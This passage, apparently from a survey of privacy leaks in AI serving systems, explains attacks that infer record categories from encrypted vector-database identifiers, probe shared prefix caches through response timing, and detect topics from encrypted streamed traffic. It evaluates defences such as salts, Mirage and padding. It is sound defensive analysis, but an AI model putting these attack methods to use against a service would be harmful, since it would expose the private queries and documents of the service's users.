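Encryption can hide the documents, their vectors and the users' questions from the company that runs the database. One method, distance-comparison-preserving encryption, scales the vectors and adds noise to them so that the server can still find approximately the nearest vectors without access to the originals. The server can often still read the identifiers of the records it returns. Other systems use techniques such as private information retrieval to hide the identifiers too, but they need more computation or communication.

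*More Than You Expect!* (Zhang, He and colleagues, November 2026) showed how much an attacker can learn from the identifiers. The attacker runs the server and watches ordinary searches without interfering. Records on the same subject tend to appear in the same results, so for each pair of records the attacker calculates the Jaccard index of the two sets of searches that returned them. If three searches returned at least one of the two records and two of those searches returned both, the index is 2/3. The attacker treats these values as links in a network and divides the network into groups.

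The groups are unlabelled at first. In one version of the attack, the attacker knows the category of 1% of the records and spreads these labels along the links. In the other, the attacker knows only roughly how common each category is and matches categories to groups of similar size. The table shows the share of records each version labelled correctly after 2,000 searches that returned 100 records each.

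| Collection | Records | Categories | Guessing the commonest category | 1% of labels known | Only category sizes known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 52,010 | 4 | 45.1% | 84.3% | 66.9% |
| Yahoo Answers | 28,781 | 10 | 31.8% | 64.9% | 36.1% |
| MedMCQA (medical exam questions) | 100,000 | 21 | 9.6% | 47.0% | 7.3% |
| CIFAR-100 (photos) | 6,982 | 100 | 5.3% | 27.8% | 1.9% |

An attacker who knew only the category sizes did well on AG News, slightly better than guessing on Yahoo Answers, and worse than guessing on the other two datasets. With 1% of the labels, the leak was clear on all four. Copying the label of the most closely linked known record was correct 79.8%, 57.1%, 40.1% and 27.5% of the time, so most of the leak comes from the identifiers rather than the attack method. The attacker also correctly inferred the subject of the searches in 87.4% of cases for AG News and 52.5%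 for MedMCQA.

The database company could therefore learn that a particular hospital letter concerns cardiology, but not what the letter says. To do this, it would need labels for about 1,000 letters in a store of 100,000. A chatbot that fetches five chunks per question would reveal fewer links per search than one that fetches 100, and the attack generally did worse with small result sets.

Disturbing the vectors more strongly reduces the quality of search results more than it reduces the attack's accuracy. Zhang, He and colleagues ran the attack on Quiver, an open-source database with distance-comparison-preserving encryption. At the strongest setting, searches returned only 69% to 77% of the true 100 nearest records, but the attack with known labels lost less than one percentage point of accuracy on every collection.

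Giving each record a permanent new identifier doesn't help either, because the links between records stay the same. Changing the identifiers regularly might help. In an idealised test where the server couldn't connect identifiers across windows of 50 to 500 searches, knowing the category sizes became useless. The attack with known labels also became much less accurate, unless the attacker could recognise the known records again in every window. The researchers present this as a measure of how much stable identifiers matter, and don't claim that a real database could hide the connection between windows so completely.

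### Separate caches, salts and selective sharing

A provider can stop cache timing attacks between users by giving each user a separate prefix cache. It can get the same effect in a shared cache by using a salt, a value that the system mixes into the label of a prompt's first block. Each later block's label depends on the previous block's label, so prompts with different salts never match. Sun and Xiao conclude that salting by account leaks nothing between accounts, as long as the victim's own visible behaviour doesn't depend on the secret text.

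Yan and Zhang (2026), in *Mirage*, found that isolation made the median time to first token about 45% longer for ordinary requests to a 14-billion-parameter model at moderate load. With smaller models and heavier loads, the time grew several-fold. The slowdown depends on how much text users would otherwise share. The salt applies from the first block, so the system must process even the public instructions at the top of every prompt separately for each salt.

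Salts also protect users only from those with a different salt. The gateways described earlier send many customers' requests through one account, so a single salt for that account leaves all those customers sharing a cache. A hospital might reasonably give all its staff one salt and each outside user a separate one, but the software that identifies the users has to pass that information on.

Selective sharing is meant to keep some of the speed of a shared cache by isolating only sensitive text. SafeKV, for example, uses a classifier to decide which cache entries are sensitive. If the classifier misses a sensitive entry, that entry stays fully exposed, and if it flags a harmless one, users lose speed needlessly. The records that a scheme keeps about cache entries can also leak information. *CacheSolidarity*, another selective scheme, marks each cached block with its owner. Sun and Xiao could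 tell from the effects of these marks whether a text was in the cache, with an advantage of 0.97 to 0.98.

### Delaying responses

A provider could instead keep one shared cache and make fast responses slower. Adding random delays is the easiest way to do this, but the delays have to be very long. Sun and Xiao's attack kept an advantage above 0.98 against an earlier proposal that adds Gaussian noise of 20 milliseconds, even on a server with other traffic. To reduce the advantage to 0.1 on an idle server, the average delay had to be between 0.15 and 4.9 seconds per response, or 9 to 16 times the time difference it was meant to hide.

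Mirage, which Yan and Zhang published in November 2026, delays only some responses. It assumes that someone who wants to recover an unknown text must try many continuations of the same opening. If the text contains H bits of uncertainty and each timed response reveals at most C bits, reliable recovery takes at least

H / C

requests. Mirage therefore keeps a score for each user and each sensitive opening. Every new continuation adds 1 to the score, which otherwise fades by 0.5% per second. With the paper's main settings, the first new continuation gets a normal, fast response. The second pushes the score above the limit of 1, and from then on the gateway holds every response to that user under that opening until at least

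max(t, Q),

where t is the time the response really took and Q is slightly more than the 97th percentile of recent response times without a cache hit. Hits and nearly all misses then start at about the same time. The gateway shifts the rest of the answer by the same amount, so the gaps between tokens don't reveal anything either. It also shuffles the order of responses that arrive together, because PromptPeek used that order as its signal. Meanwhile, the processor uses the cache as usual and goes on to other work.

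Yan and Zhang tested Mirage in SGLang with 500 text samples and models from the Qwen, DeepSeek and Llama families. Mirage reduced three published attacks to roughly the level of guessing. They also report that it withstood an adaptive attacker who knew the policy, and that the server handled up to 1.6 times as many requests as with isolation.

Users gain less speed than that suggests. The defence never delays openings that the operator has classified as public. Under a sensitive opening, however, any different text counts as a new continuation, so by the paper's formula a nurse's second question about the same letter would trigger the delay. Later responses to her would then be about as slow as with isolation, although the provider would still save computing time. The defence also scores each authenticated user separately, so an attacker with eight accounts could apparently test eight possible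 doses without delay.

### Where the saved time goes

*Where the Savings Go*, also by Sun and Xiao, examines the requests waiting behind a cache hit. This kind of delay doesn't affect them. An attacker who has sent some of those requests can detect the hit from their timing and ignore the response to the guess itself. The attacker's requests contain random text that nobody else has used, so they are unrelated to the sensitive opening.

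Timing the requests behind a guess often gives a clearer signal than timing the guess itself, which is the signal that delays are meant to hide. For a hit of only 16 tokens on an idle server, timing the guess gave an advantage of 0.07, while timing the requests behind it gave 0.987. Against defences that hide only the response to the guess, a single attempt still gave an advantage of 0.96 to 0.99 on vLLM and SGLang. In a test on a retrieval system with 429 stored chunks and an undefended cache, the attacker knew when the victim asked a question and had to pick which of four chunks the system had retrieved first. The attacker chose correctly 97% of the time on an idle server and 85% at half load, compared with 25% for a random choice.

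The two papers' assumptions conflict. Yan and Zhang reason that a delayed hit looks the same as a real miss to the attacker, while the processor time it saves goes to other waiting requests. Sun and Xiao's attacker owns some of those waiting requests. Mirage's proof limits what the delayed responses reveal, so it can be mathematically correct without covering leakage through those other requests. Mirage might work better in a chatbot where every request starts with the same monitored instructions, because the attacker's extra requests would then trigger delays too.

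The papers also assume different goals for the attacker. Mirage protects against recovering an unknown text, which takes many guesses. Checking whether someone has recently used one known discharge letter is a yes-or-no question, so H is at most 1 bit and one request can be enough. Mirage's main settings leave exactly one request undelayed. Yan and Zhang mention a stricter setting that also delays the first request, which protects against this check but gives up the fast first response.

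Sun and Xiao prove a more general limit. A user who gets a faster answer because a stranger sent the same text earlier learns something about the stranger, and that user could be an attacker. If a system limits an attacker's advantage to at most ε, the speed that any user gains from text written by k other accounts is at most proportional to kε. If ε is zero, only the provider can benefit from sharing across accounts, by saving computing costs.

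Delaying responses to hide shared cache hits is difficult. The system would have to calculate when each response would have left a server without shared hits and release it then. It can only estimate how long the skipped work would have taken, so a busy server would have to slow down every step that might contain a hit. Sun and Xiao recommend a separate cache salt for each group of users who trust one another.

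The paper's own attack needs a quiet moment, and it works much less well when a service spreads requests over several servers without regard to their caches. When four servers took turns, one attempt for a text of 1,024 tokens had an advantage of only 0.02 to 0.11. Trying all four servers raised this to between 0.34 and 0.41. Spreading requests this way is a poor defence because ordinary users lose cache hits at the same rate as the attacker.

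### Hiding the shape of encrypted traffic

*Whisper Leak* tested three defences against topic detection: adding random padding to each message, sending tokens in batches, and injecting extra packets. Each made the attack less effective, but none stopped it.

Random padding protects words better than topics. For example, suppose a service adds between 0 and 15 characters to each message, with every length equally likely. A four-character token then produces a size between 4 and 19, and a seven-character token produces a size between 7 and 22. From one message, an observer could tell the two apart with an advantage of only 3/16, or about 0.19. The service sends each message once, so the observer can't average the padding away for a particular token, and reconstructing the sentence becomes very hard.

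Topic detection can use the whole answer, so an observer can average out random padding. The padding has a standard deviation of 4.6 characters per message, but its average over 400 messages has a standard deviation of only 0.23. The observer can therefore still estimate the average token length quite precisely, and can also see the number of messages and the gaps between them.

Padding every message to the same size would completely remove the size signal but leave the timing signal. In the *Whisper Leak* tests, this padding would have removed most of the leak for Mistral's large model, but less of it for Google's and Anthropic's models, where timing was about as informative as size.

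Those models already sent several tokens per message, and classifiers trained on the batched traffic still scored well above guessing, so batching alone did not prevent the leakage. Batching seems to make it harder to reconstruct text. In the 2024 study by Weiss and colleagues, the attack succeeded less than half as often on OpenAI's API, which sent tokens in pairs, as on ChatGPT in a browser, though the two services may have differed in other ways. Batching also delays the output slightly. At 50 tokens per second, the first token in a batch of five is held back by 80 milliseconds.

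Injected packets disguise the number of messages and the gaps between them, but they use extra bandwidth. An attacker can train the classifier on traffic with the same kind of injection, so a test using a classifier trained on ordinary traffic would overstate the protection.

All three defences apply to the answer, but the question is also sent over the network. In the 2026 benchmark by Pouryousef and colleagues, the size of the encrypted request alone was enough to identify the kind of task about half the time. Padding short requests to a common size would add little overhead, because each answer has only one request.

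### The defences compared

| Defence | Channel | Measured residual leakage | Cost | Adaptive test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise, σ = 0.01 | Embeddings | BLEU 48.8, compared with 62.5 without noise (GTR) | Retrieval score about 5% lower on SciFact | Yes, with a trained denoiser |
| Rounding to 8 bits | Embeddings | BLEU 16 to 27, compared with 36 to 63 | Almost none | No, the attack model was not retrained |
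| Shadow queries | Embeddings | Average ROUGE-1 of 34, compared with 91 for the standard attack without a defence | Ten vectors per document, retrieval score 0.016 lower on average | Yes, but only on 32-token documents |
| Encrypted search with visible identifiers | Returned records | Correct category for 27% to 84% of records, with 1% of labels known | 23% to 31% of true results lost at the strongest setting | Yes, the attack targets the identifiers |
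| Separate caches or salts | Prefix cache | None between users with different salts, by proof | Median wait about 45% longer in one test | The proof covers it, unless a gateway merges users |
| Selective sharing | Prefix cache | Advantage of 0.97 to 0.98 through owner marks in one scheme | Slower responses for isolated text | Yes |
| Random delay | Prefix cache | Advantage above 0.98 with 20 ms of noise | 0.15 to 4.9 seconds per response to reach 0.1 | Yes, through queued requests |
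| Mirage | Prefix cache | Near guessing for three attacks that recover text, but 0.96 to 0.99 through queued requests for defences of this type | Delay from a user's second new continuation of a sensitive opening | Yes, for attacks that time the delayed responses |
| Padding, batching or injected packets | Encrypted traffic | Topic detection weaker but still possible, with a score of 64% from timing alone for one model | Bandwidth, or a short delay | In part, with classifiers trained on timing alone or on batched traffic |
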